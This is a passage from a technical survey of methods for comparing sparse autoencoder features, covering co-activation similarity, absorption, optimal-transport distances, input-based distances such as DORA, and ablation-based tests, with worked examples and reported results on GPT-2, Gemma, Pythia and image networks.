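A quarter of the energy therefore gives a similarity of 0.5, just as a quarter of the positions did for features of equal strength. If a feature for days of the week splits into seven equal features, each has a similarity of 0.38 with the original and 0 with the other six. With a hundred equal features, the similarity with the original would be 0.1. Yet the narrow feature's meaning always lies entirely within the broad one's. The decoder cosine is 1 for all these pairs, because every feature in the model has the same direction.

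Energy depends on strength as well as frequency. Suppose a broad feature is active at 98 tokens, with strength 4 at two of them and strength 1 at the other 96. The two strong tokens contribute 32 to the sum of squares and the rest contribute 96. A narrow feature that takes over just the two strong tokens therefore has a quarter of the broad feature's energy and a similarity of 0.5 with it. Their Jaccard similarity is 2/98, or about 0.02.

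The overlap coefficient is 1 when a narrow feature is active only where a broad one is, so it detects inclusion. However, it is also 1 for any feature compared with one that is active everywhere. O'Neill and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by reporting the overlap as a share of each feature separately, but this gives two numbers instead of a distance.

### Absorption

Splitting lowers the similarity between a broad feature and its parts. Absorption can reduce it to zero, as in the earlier example of music and jazz, because the broad feature stops being active wherever the specific one replaces it.

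Suppose one SAE has separate features for animals and dogs, whose directions are at right angles. Both are equally active on mentions of dogs, which account for 36% of the animal feature's energy. Their co-activation similarity is √0.36 = 0.6. In a second SAE, the dog feature has absorbed the animal feature on these mentions. Its direction is an equal mixture of "dog" and "animal", and the animal feature is active only for other animals. Both SAEs reconstruct the same hidden states, but a penalty on the sum of activations is lower for the second.

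In the second SAE, the co-activation similarity between "animal" and "dog" falls to 0, while their decoder cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. Both measures change even though the language model and the meanings of "animal" and "dog" stay the same.

Absorption also affects comparisons between the two SAEs. The two dog features are active at the same tokens with proportional strength, so their co-activation similarity is 1. But the second SAE's dog feature also carries the information that a dog is an animal, and the cosine between the two features' directions is only 0.71. The original animal feature has a co-activation similarity of 0.8 with the reduced animal feature and 0.6 with the new dog feature, so pairing it with only one of them would miss part of the change.

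### Comparing whole dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to allow for features with several counterparts. (Optimal transport can also compare the activating passages of two features, which is a separate use.) Each feature has a mass equal to its share of its SAE's total energy. A transport plan divides the mass of every feature in the first SAE among features in the second, so that each feature in the second receives a total equal to its own mass. The method multiplies each amount of mass moved by the squared co-activation distance, $2 - 2\rho$, and looks for a plan that keeps the sum small. An added penalty spreads the mass over more partners, which makes the plan less sensitive to small changes in the data.

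In the absorption example, the ideal plan without this penalty sends 64% of the animal feature's mass to the reduced animal feature and 36% to the new dog feature. These are exactly the proportions of energy that stayed and that was absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for a model with only these features. In a full dictionary, all the other features compete for the same mass, so one can't read the energy split as directly from the plan.

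They tested the method on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. They trained five SAEs with 64 features each on the same data from different random starts. At a threshold of 0.7, only 1% of features had a counterpart in another SAE by decoder cosine, but about 30% did by co-activation similarity. Some of this gap is due to chance overlap. With 16 of the 64 features active at every token, two unrelated features each active a quarter of the time would have a similarity of about 0.25. When the researchers subtracted each feature's average activation, the mean similarity of the best one-to-one matches fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

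### Dependence on the text

Suvorikova and colleagues then compared the same SAEs on two sets of 768 stories, one with words for animals and one with words for family members. The mean transport cost between SAEs was 1.028 on the animal stories and 1.054 on the family stories, on a scale from 0 to 2. Because of the penalty, even comparing an SAE with itself gave a cost of about 0.38 to 0.39, so the absolute values overstate the disagreement. The difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.030) was small but consistent. When the researchers trained 20 SAEs, it had the same sign for all 190 pairs.

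A change of topic can affect the cost by making some features more active, which gives them more weight, and by changing the similarities between features. Suvorikova and colleagues separated these effects by combining the weights from one topic with the similarities from the other. The weights accounted for 64% of the difference and the similarities for 36%. In this experiment, the average distance between features depended only slightly on whether the stories were about animals or families.

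The overall difference between topics did not carry over to larger models. With ten SAEs for each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero. Topic still had some effect. In an analysis of five GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, the changed similarities raised the cost on family stories by 0.0027 and the changed weights lowered it by 0.0029, so the two nearly cancelled out. Where individual features' mass went also varied with topic. In the larger models, between 55 and 73 of 120 such comparisons differed significantly, depending on the model and the size of the SAE.

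One pair of features from the TinyStories-1M experiment shows how hard it is to summarise a match in a single number. Both features had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On the family stories, the plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's mass. This suggests that the first feature corresponds to about half of the second, although a list of top tokens would suggest that they are the same.

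The percentages imply that the second feature has about 1.8 times as much mass as the first, but this alone doesn't prove that its meaning is broader. A feature that was active at exactly the same tokens as the first, but 1.34 times as strongly, would produce the same asymmetry. Some separate evidence suggests that the second feature is broader, since words for family members accounted for 81% of the first feature's energy and only 54% of the second's.

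Agreement between SAEs was also much worse for features with little energy. In the three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked features by energy on a separate set of stories. The strongest features, which together had half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the transport cost. The weakest, which together had a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. The strong group had at most 16 features, which were often active on punctuation and common function words. Two SAEs can therefore match well overall but poorly on rarer features, which are more likely to represent specific subjects.

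Rare features are also the hardest to measure. A feature that is active at one token in 10,000 would appear only two or three times in the samples that Lan and colleagues used, too few for a reliable correlation. Suvorikova and colleagues ran a simulation in which one document in 200 had a large effect on the result. With samples of 64 documents, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained all the true values only 27.5% of the time, because most samples included none of these rare documents. With 4,096 documents, the intervals contained all the true values 93.5% of the time.

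## Evidence from the inputs that activate each feature

Features for Monday and Tuesday may never be active at the same token, but the sentences in which they are active probably look much alike. To compute an input-based distance, researchers collect the passages that activate each feature and measure how far apart the two collections are. Two features can therefore count as close even if they are never active together. The result depends heavily on how researchers choose to measure the distance between individual passages.

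### DORA's Extreme-Activation distance

An early example is *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), which compared single neurons in image networks, as well as the scores that a network gives to each class of image. Its Extreme-Activation distance uses the network's own responses to compare the images that most activate each of two features.

To compare features $i$ and $j$, one collects images that strongly activate $i$ and others that strongly activate $j$, and records how both features respond to both sets. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of feature $j$ on feature $i$'s images. Each set of images gives a vector with two numbers, and the distance depends on the angle between these vectors:

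$$r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j), \qquad d(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(r_{ij},\, r_{ji})}{2}}$$

If each feature has an average activation of 10 on its own images and 8 on the other's, the vectors are (10, 8) and (8, 10), and the distance is 0.11. If each is inactive on the other's images, the vectors are at right angles and the distance is 0.71.

This pairwise version can't give a small distance to two features that never respond to the same image. A second version, which Bykov and colleagues call layer-wise, can do so because it records how every feature in the layer responds to each set of images and compares these longer lists. Suppose a layer has features for huskies, malamutes, fur and snow. If the husky images give average activations of (5, 0, 4, 4) and the malamute images give (0, 5, 4, 4), the pairwise distance is still 0.71, but the layer-wise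 distance is 0.47, because both sets of images also activate the features for fur and snow. Sahlgren similarly compares words by their neighbours.

The images can be real or synthetic. For real images, Bykov and colleagues split a dataset into blocks and take the image from each block that activates the feature most, since a single top image can be misleading. For example, in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the image that most activates one network's score for Siberian huskies is labelled "dogsled". For synthetic images, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to increase the feature's activation.

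Synthetic images let researchers compare features without any data. This is useful when a company has not released its training data, or when the available images lack the relevant concept. For example, CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has a neuron for Star Wars, but ImageNet has no suitable pictures to reveal it. A dataset can also produce misleading correlations between features. In one network, the scores for "tennis ball" and "toy terrier" had a correlation of 0.51 on ImageNet's validation images, and Bykov and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected the network's general behaviour or only the choice of photographs.

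### Agreement with WordNet

Bykov and colleagues checked the distances against meaning using class scores, because each class has a name. They computed three distances between the classes in WordNet, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy. One counts the steps between two concepts, another takes a logarithm of that count, and the third depends on how specific their closest shared category is. They took a fourth distance from Word2Vec, a model that learns word vectors from text. They correlated each of the four with the distances computed from the networks.

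The table gives the average correlation across all four benchmarks and eight networks for each dataset. CIFAR-100 is a smaller image dataset with 100 classes.

| Distance between class scores | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Extreme-Activation, real images, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Extreme-Activation, real images, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Extreme-Activation, synthetic images, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
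| Extreme-Activation, synthetic images, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The layer-wise distance with real images agreed best with the benchmarks in all sixteen networks. This is some evidence that comparing activating inputs provides information that ordinary correlation doesn't. The synthetic version did worse on average than ordinary correlation, although Bykov and colleagues describe it as on par with measures that use data.

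These correlations don't show that the method would work equally well for features inside a network. Every class score had a known meaning from training, whereas most neurons and SAE features have no label to check. The researchers also chose settings, such as the number of images, partly by how well the distances from one of the networks agreed with the same benchmarks. They call the benchmarks human-defined, but nobody rated how far apart the classes were. WordNet is a taxonomy that people built, and Word2Vec learns its distances from text.

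In an image network, two features can have similar inputs because unrelated things look alike, so a small distance does not always mean that the features are similar or related in the usual sense. In one network, the scores for "fountain" and "fireboat" were close, possibly because both classes involve jets of water, and so were those for "steam locomotive" and "volcano", possibly because both involve clouds of smoke.

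### Outlier features

Bykov and colleagues mainly wanted to find features that were far from all the others, assuming these might represent something the network should not rely on. Their first test used a network trained to recognise both 200 classes of everyday photographs and 10 handwritten digits. They applied standard outlier-detection methods to the distances alone to pick out the digit scores. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average result was 0.89 for the pairwise synthetic distance, 0.80 for correlation and 0.76 for the layer-wise synthetic distance. The layer-wise distance had agreed better with WordNet, so the best distance for one purpose isn't necessarily the best for another.

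They then applied the method to the last hidden layer of the image network ResNet18. Neuron 154 was one of the outliers, and its synthetic images contained patterns resembling Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but the neuron's activation distinguished images with added Chinese characters from the originals with a score of 0.94 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Its nearest neighbours were also sensitive to such characters. In another network, DenseNet121, a neuron that detected Latin text scored 0.84 before further training on chest X-rays and 0.81 afterwards.

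In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, which is unusual for such a late layer, but the other outliers seemed to represent rare, legitimate concepts. A large distance is therefore a reason to inspect a feature, but it does not show whether anything is wrong with it.

### From averages to sets of inputs

The Extreme-Activation distance averages responses over all of a feature's images, which can hide differences between those images. For example, some CLIP neurons respond both to a picture of a pizza and to the written word "pizza", and an average over both kinds of image may not accurately describe either kind.

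Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also use an average, but of vectors from a separate model. They crop each neuron's most activating images to the part that activates it, turn each crop into a vector with a model such as CLIP, and average the vectors. The cosine between two neurons' averages measures how similar the neurons are. Because all the vectors come from the same outside model, this method can compare neurons from different networks. In experiments on ImageNet, 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average.

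Averages can make very different features look identical. Suppose passages lie along a line, and one feature is active at positions 0 and 10 while another is active only at 5. Both average positions are 5, so the distance between them is zero, even though every passage that activates the first feature is 5 away from every passage that activates the second.

### The optimal-transport distance

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare whole sets of positions instead of averaging. They use the same mathematics as Suvorikova and colleagues, but transport weight between two features' activating positions rather than between two dictionaries.

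For each feature, the method uses the $K$ token positions where the feature is most active, with $K$ usually set to 500. Dividing each activation by the sum of all $K$ activations gives weights that add up to 1. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by the same number therefore doesn't change its weights, which helps when comparing layers with different scales.

Cao and colleagues next represent every position as a point in a shared space. Hidden states at different layers have different coordinates, but every token has a hidden state at each layer. To match features between two layers, they use the hidden states of one layer for both features. For example, if a layer-12 feature is active at a token, they compare that token's layer-13 hidden state with the positions of the layer-13 features. To group features from many layers, they join each token's hidden states from all layers into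 one vector.

The last step is to find the cheapest way to move the weight of one feature onto the other. If $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the points for positions $p$ and $q$, the distance is

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, \|z_p - z_q\|$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight that moves from position $p$ of the first feature to position $q$ of the second. As in a transport plan between dictionaries, each position sends or receives exactly its own weight.

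For example, suppose passages lie along a line and each feature has two passages, each with weight ½. One feature's passages are at 0 and 10, and another's are at 1 and 11. The plan with the shortest average move takes 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, so the transport distance is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The opposite pairing would give ½ × 11 + ½ × 9 = 10. If the second feature's passages are instead at 30 and 31, the transport distance is ½ × 30 + ½ × 21 = 25.5. The features share no passage in either case, so a measure of overlap would be the same, but the transport distance is much larger in the second case.

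The weights matter too. If the first feature in the 1-and-11 example has weight 0.8 at 0 and 0.2 at 10, its passages no longer pair one-to-one with the second feature's. Weight of 0.5 moves from 0 to 1, 0.3 from 0 to 11, and 0.2 from 10 to 11. Although the passages are in the same positions, the total of weight times distance rises to 0.5 + 3.3 + 0.2 = 4.

Cao and colleagues prove that the nearest match is reliable if the sampling error is small enough. For example, if the best candidate has a true distance of 4 and the next best a true distance of 5, errors below 0.5 in each estimate can't reverse their order. The true distance here is the one that unlimited text would give in the same shared space, so the proof doesn't cover errors that arise because the space represents meaning badly.

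### Tests of feature matching

Cao and colleagues tested the method by matching features between layers of Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. They sampled 100 features for each pair of layers and found the closest counterpart of each. A language model wrote a caption for each feature from the text that activated it, and classified each pair of captions as similar, perhaps similar or different. Accuracy is the share of pairs classified as similar, averaged over five runs of the classification.

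The two main alternatives compare the features' decoder directions. One uses the cosine similarity between the two directions. The other scales each direction by its feature's smallest positive activation, then measures the straight-line distance between them.

| Layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | Scaled decoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
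| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |

The advantage is large in Gemma and mostly small in GPT-2. This may be due more to where the researchers trained the SAEs than to the models themselves. In GPT-2, they used the main hidden state, which each layer modifies and passes on, so a direction can keep its meaning from one layer to the next. In Gemma, they used what one part of each layer adds to the hidden state. Two layers may add different things in response to similar text, which would make directions a poor guide to meaning. The models and the types of SAE also differed, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

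For GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, transport leads the decoder cosine by only 2 features in 100. When Cao and colleagues evaluated the same transport settings again for another experiment, accuracy was 72.2% instead of 68.2%, though the matches were nearly the same. This 4-point difference is twice as large as transport's lead. The 38-point gap for Gemma's layers 12 and 13 is much too large for such variation to explain.

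Most of that gap doesn't depend on optimal transport. Cao and colleagues tried replacing each feature's set of positions with its weighted average in the shared space. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the average's accuracy was 55.2%, slightly below the 58.6% for transport. Between layers 12 and 25, the average did better, at 39.6% against 33.6%. In GPT-2, the two methods were within 3 percentage points of each other. Describing features by where they are active therefore seems to matter much more than keeping the positions separate.

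Transport has a clearer advantage when grouping features in a circuit. Cao and colleagues divided circuits of 50 features into 5 groups, sampled features from each group, and had a language model caption the group from half of the sample. The model then used the caption to distinguish the other half from an equal number of features outside the group. In Gemma, it was right 60% of the time for groups made with transport, 56% for averages and 52% for decoder cosine. Guessing would give 50%, so even the transport groups were only moderately recognisable. In GPT-2, decoder cosine did as well as transport, at 69%.

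### What the judge can detect

The accuracy figures favour methods that use activating text, because the judge reads captions based on the passages where a feature is most active. The transport distance compares hidden states at almost the same kind of passage, while decoder directions don't use this text. The test therefore shows only that features with nearby hidden states where they are most active tend to receive similar captions, not that the features have similar meanings. Using one language model to write and grade the captions adds to the problem by creating what *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a self-referential loop with little human oversight.

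Cao and colleagues also ran a test without captions, in which they replaced features in one layer with their matches from the other and measured how well the language model then predicted text. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the loss was 2.74784 for transport, 2.74774 for the decoder cosine and 2.74781 for the scaled decoder distance. The decoder cosine had the lowest loss, and so the best result, even though the judge had accepted only a fifth of its matches. These differences, in the fourth decimal place, are too small to support Cao and colleagues' interpretation of their good results on this test as a sign that matched features have the same functional role.

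In GPT-2, the losses differ more, but no method had the lowest loss for every pair of layers. The scaled decoder distance had the lowest loss between layers 5 and 11, at 3.800 against 3.806 for transport. Transport had the lowest loss between layers 0 and 11, at 3.828 against 3.833.

The methods also barely differ in the share of variation in the hidden states that the replacement preserves. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, this share was 0.9115 for transport and 0.9114 for both decoder methods. Delisle and Tan warn that a high value can be misleading, because reconstructing one dominant component of the hidden states accurately can hide large errors in everything else.

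The best independent evidence comes from a test using arithmetic. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma all 100 sums of two single digits, from "0+0=" to "9+9=", and recorded where each feature was active at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a ten-by-ten grid, where a feature for "the first number is 5" fills one row. Ten volunteers compared these grids for 100 features without knowing which method had proposed each match. They could mark a match as valid, best, or neither, and they ranked the transport method's matches substantially higher than those of the other methods.

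This test doesn't depend on captions, and the grid makes a feature's function on these sums unusually clear. But two features with the same grid are active on the same sums, so a simple correlation of activations might have found them too. Cao and colleagues did not include such a correlation in their comparison. They also did not report separate results for pairs that are never active together, where an input-based distance should have its greatest advantage. It remains untested whether the distance would place Monday close to Tuesday for the right reasons.

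### What the strongest examples leave out

All of these methods describe a feature by the inputs that activate it strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out in ResNet-50, an image network. They switched off each neuron in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

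Inputs that activate a feature weakly can also have a different subject from those that activate it strongly. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Another responded to birds at every activation strength, but the kind of bird varied with the strength. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that a neuron's highest and lowest activations lead to different categories of explanation.

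This can distort the transport distance. Suppose feature A has activation 10 at 500 positions about skiing and activation 2 at 5,000 positions about dogs. Feature B is active only at the same 500 skiing positions, with equal activation at each. With $K = 500$, the distance between A and B is zero. If every active position is included, the dog positions hold two thirds of A's weight. If each dog position is 30 away from every skiing position, the distance between A and B is then 20.

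SAE features are active on far fewer inputs than most neurons, so their strongest examples may be more representative, but those examples could still cover only a small part of what a feature does. For Gemma, Cao and colleagues searched 1.28 million tokens. A feature active at 1% of these would have 12,800 activating positions, and the top 500 would be about 4% of them.

The paper's own tests suggest that adding more positions soon stops improving accuracy. When features were compared between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, accuracy was 37.6% with one position per feature, 61.0% with 16, and 59.2% with 500. But the judge's captions also came from the strongest examples, so the scores couldn't reflect any benefit from capturing weaker activations.

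Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing examples differently. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) keeps the first 100 examples that reach at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation, instead of the top 100, to get a more varied set. DORA's blocks have a similar effect, because the most strongly activating image out of 50 is usually less extreme than the most strongly activating out of thousands. Blocks of 50 also gave the closest agreement with WordNet and Word2Vec. But neither approach covers the whole range of activations.

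An input-based distance also depends on the choice of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out or handing over an object. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Two features could therefore be close together when the distance is computed on Quora but far apart when it is computed on Wikipedia.

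Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that a direction isn't necessarily meaningful just because the sentences that activate it most share a pattern. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. These results concern neurons and whole sentences, and SAE features may be more consistent. The results are still a reason to compare any measured distance with distances between random directions, in more than one collection of text.

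Even a representative set of examples shows only what tends to be present when a feature is active. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this evidence is correlational and doesn't show which part of the input caused the activation.

### Distance between hidden states

Features other than the two being compared also affect the transport distance. A hidden state contains the contributions of all the features active at that position, so these other features can account for most of the distance between two hidden states.

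Two positions where the same feature is active can be much farther apart than two positions where different features are active in similar contexts. Suppose that 40 features are active at every position, each contributing a vector of length one at right angles to the others. The Monday feature is active at one position and the Tuesday feature at another, and the positions share 29 of their 39 other features. Replacing Monday with Tuesday adds 2 to the squared distance between the positions, and the ten unshared features on each side add 20, for a total of 22. If Monday is instead active at both positions but they share none of their other features, the squared distance is 78.

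Optimal transport makes up for some of this, because it can pair each position with one that has a similar context. If Monday and Tuesday occur in the same range of contexts, most of their positions can be paired closely, so the distance between their features will be small. But the distance between features for judges and courts will also be small if they appear in the same reports. The method may therefore group features that are merely related along with those that are similar. In a circuit that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Cao and colleagues' method grouped features for various contexts involving government and US courts, which share a broad subject.

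Like the decoder cosine, the transport distance depends on the coordinates used for the hidden states. Suppose all of feature A's positions lie at (0, 0), all of B's at (3, 0) and all of C's at (0, 2), so that C is A's nearest neighbour. Doubling the second coordinate moves C to (0, 4) and makes B the nearest. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance may not suit the shape of a model's hidden states, and they suggest replacing it in future work. The dominant components that Delisle and Tan describe could cause a similar problem, since a few very large coordinates can outweigh all the others in a straight-line distance.

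Comparing inputs with an outside model, as Dreyer and colleagues do, avoids depending on the coordinates of the network under study. The result depends instead on which inputs the outside model represents as similar, and that model may not capture a distinction that the network uses.

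## Evidence from removing features and watching the output

A feature's activating passages show when it is active, but not how it affects the model's output. Researchers measure that effect by ablation, which means removing the feature's contribution and recording how the output changes. Two features with different directions and different activating passages might have the same effect.

### How ablation works

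To measure output-effect similarity, researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution from the hidden state, then let the remaining layers run as usual. An SAE doesn't rebuild hidden states perfectly, so if they compared the original model with a reconstruction that lacks one feature, the difference would include the SAE's own errors. They can avoid this by subtracting the contribution from the original hidden state, or by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it.

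For some purposes, such as editing a model or merging two nodes in a circuit, a difference in function between two features matters more than a difference in direction. Comparing directions isn't enough to tell whether the features do the same thing, because Suvorikova and colleagues proved that directions at right angles can have identical effects.

Ablation can make a feature look less important than it is. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested features for names in GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". Removing the feature for the correct name reduced that name's lead over the other by 0.67 logits on average, and had almost no effect on sentences with other answers. But the model answered 98% of the prompts correctly even when fifteen such features were removed at once. The paper attributes this to redundant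 pathways for the task in the network.

Comparing two features by the effects of removing each one can fail when the features are redundant. Suppose a token's score equals the larger of two features' activations, and both are 1. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. The features are perfect substitutes, but their output-effect similarity is undefined because neither has any effect when removed alone.

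### Similar effects, causal links and similar meanings

Ablation can support the claim that two features have similar effects, or that one feature causes another to be active. Neither claim means that the features have similar meanings.

Features with similar effects can differ in meaning. A feature for the end of a question and one for the end of a recipe step might both make a line break more likely. Features can also have nearly the same meaning but different effects. For example, a feature for dogs in English text and one for dogs in French text may raise the scores of words in different languages.

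A causal link between two features is different from similarity in meaning. In the phrase "not good", a feature for negation might help to activate a later feature for criticism. Removing the first would then weaken the second, although negation and criticism are not similar. Two duplicate features at the same layer have the same meaning but can't activate each other.

### Matched directions and matched effects

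Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to test whether features with matching directions have matching effects. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different random starts and paired features one-to-one by decoder cosine. A pair passed if the relative squared difference between its effects was at most 0.25, the same threshold as in the test with reassigned encoder weights.

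Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions. So matching by direction finds features with similar effects, but in some settings most matches fail.

Part of the reason is that a good match has to be very close. Li's formula for the difference between two features' contributions to the hidden state is $1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,s_{\text{dec}}\,\rho$. Even if the features are always active together in fixed proportion ($\rho = 1$), its minimum over the ratio of strengths $r$ is $1 - s_{\text{dec}}^2$. For a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for calling two features the same, this is 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. Such a pair can pass only if the later layers reduce the difference.

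Li's rule for predicting which pairs would pass was correspondingly strict, requiring a cosine of at least 0.96 between decoder directions and at least 0.71 between encoder weights. It was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting. A rule that used the difference between the contributions themselves was wrong for at most 1.3%.

These results are about what features do, not what they mean. Li also wanted to know whether a feature that passed would keep the same name in the other SAE, but could name too few features from the object labels in the images to find out.

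### Features with the right direction that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* looks at how matching by direction goes wrong in a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The network represents 22 of them well. For each of these true features, the test finds the SAE feature with the closest direction, activates the true feature alone, and removes the SAE feature. The ablation specificity is the drop in the true feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the removal affects all outputs about equally.

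The median specificity was 169 for a well-trained SAE and zero for a deliberately poor one. With both SAEs pooled, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the specificity was 0.657, so a closer direction usually meant a more specific effect. But pooling a good SAE with a bad one can produce some correlation by itself. When the two were analysed separately in a second run, leaving out features that never fired, the correlation was 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one, so the cosine was less informative for the SAE that most needed checking.

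The poor SAE's median was zero because 17 of its 22 matched features never became active when the true feature was present. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 77% of features that had passed a cosine threshold of 0.90. However, SAEs with these settings reached that threshold for only about 11% of true features, so most of the 17 were already poor matches. In the second run, which counted only matches above the threshold, 3 of 18 never became active in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

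All five had absolute cosines above 0.98. The toy network had given some pairs of true features opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. Because a ReLU passes only positive values, that feature was active for one member of the pair and inactive for the other. The test ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the SAE feature as a nearly perfect match even for the member that didn't activate it. With the sign included, that cosine is close to −1, which means the two directions are nearly as far apart as possible.

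The paper at first attributed such failures to TopK selecting other features instead. In the second run, this explained only one failure, a borderline feature with a cosine of 0.92 that met the threshold on one computer system but not on another.

The opposite pairs also show that a distance based only on ablation can miss effects that appear when a feature is added. Removing the shared SAE feature had no effect on the silent member of a pair, since there was nothing to remove, but pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction raised that member's output, with specificities of 143 to 310.

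The evidence from a real model is limited. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of the 7 matched features never fired on its concept. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Being a concept's nearest neighbour by cosine is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents that concept.

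### When one feature activates another

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* tests whether cosines reveal causal links between features in Pythia-160M. It examines triples with three roles:

- A state feature is already present in the hidden state after layer 7.
- An update feature is part of what layer 8's MLP adds to the hidden state. (The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.)
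- A target feature is present in the hidden state after layer 8.

The researchers used 20 million tokens to find triples in which the state and update features together predicted the target better than either did alone. At positions where both were active, they removed the update feature and measured the change in the target. They called an effect strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

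Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had strong effects. In 88.0% of these, the target had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both the state feature and the update feature, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4. Tracing features through the network by looking for similar directions would miss most of these links.

A high cosine was still a good sign of a link. When the update and target features had a cosine of at least 0.7, removing the update feature had a strong effect in 70.2% of those triples, compared with about 14% of the rest. But only 3,211 triples had such a high cosine, so they made up 6% of the strong effects.

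The result for the larger Gemma-3-4B was weaker. To save computing time, the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. They found 12,139 strong effects, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of them. Ranking triples only by the cosine between update and target would have found 68.2% of these effects. The two models also had different types of SAE, so the gap between their results may not be due to the models themselves.

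A modest change in a feature's activation can count as a strong effect. If a feature is active at 1% of tokens, always with strength 10, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 1, so a drop from 10 to 8 counts as strong. The triples also overlap, because the same update and target features can appear with many different state features, so the 38,125 strong effects represent fewer than 38,125 separate links.

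There is also a mathematical reason to expect decoder cosines to miss links. Removing an update feature with activation $h_u$ and direction $d_u$ subtracts $h_u d_u$ from the hidden state. If $w_t$ holds the target's encoder weights, the input to the target's ReLU falls by

$$h_u\,(w_t \cdot d_u)$$

This expression depends on how $d_u$ lines up with the weights that detect the target. The decoder cosine instead compares $d_u$ with the target's decoder direction $d_t$, which doesn't appear in the expression. In the TopK SAEs used for Pythia, the removal can also change which features are among the K strongest, and so switch the target on or off indirectly.

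The experiment shows that cosines are a poor way to find out how features produce one another, which it was designed to test, but it does not show that they fail to measure similarity in meaning. If negation helps to activate criticism, the two still differ in meaning, so their cosine should be low. Showing that the cosine fails as a measure of meaning would require pairs of features with low cosines and independent evidence of similar meaning.

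### The same feature in different contexts

Comparing the effects of two features is simplest if each has a typical effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tests whether this is true. Its method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one feature in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits. The paper applies this method to three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

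Each removal gives a vector of changes, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. After scaling these vectors to length one, the method averages the cosine between every pair of contexts. For $n$ contexts with scaled effects $v_1, \dots, v_n$, this average is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b$$

The consistency score is 1 if removing the feature always changes the output in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions have nothing in common. If the changes share no single direction, we can test for weaker patterns, such as effects that vary but stay within a few dimensions.

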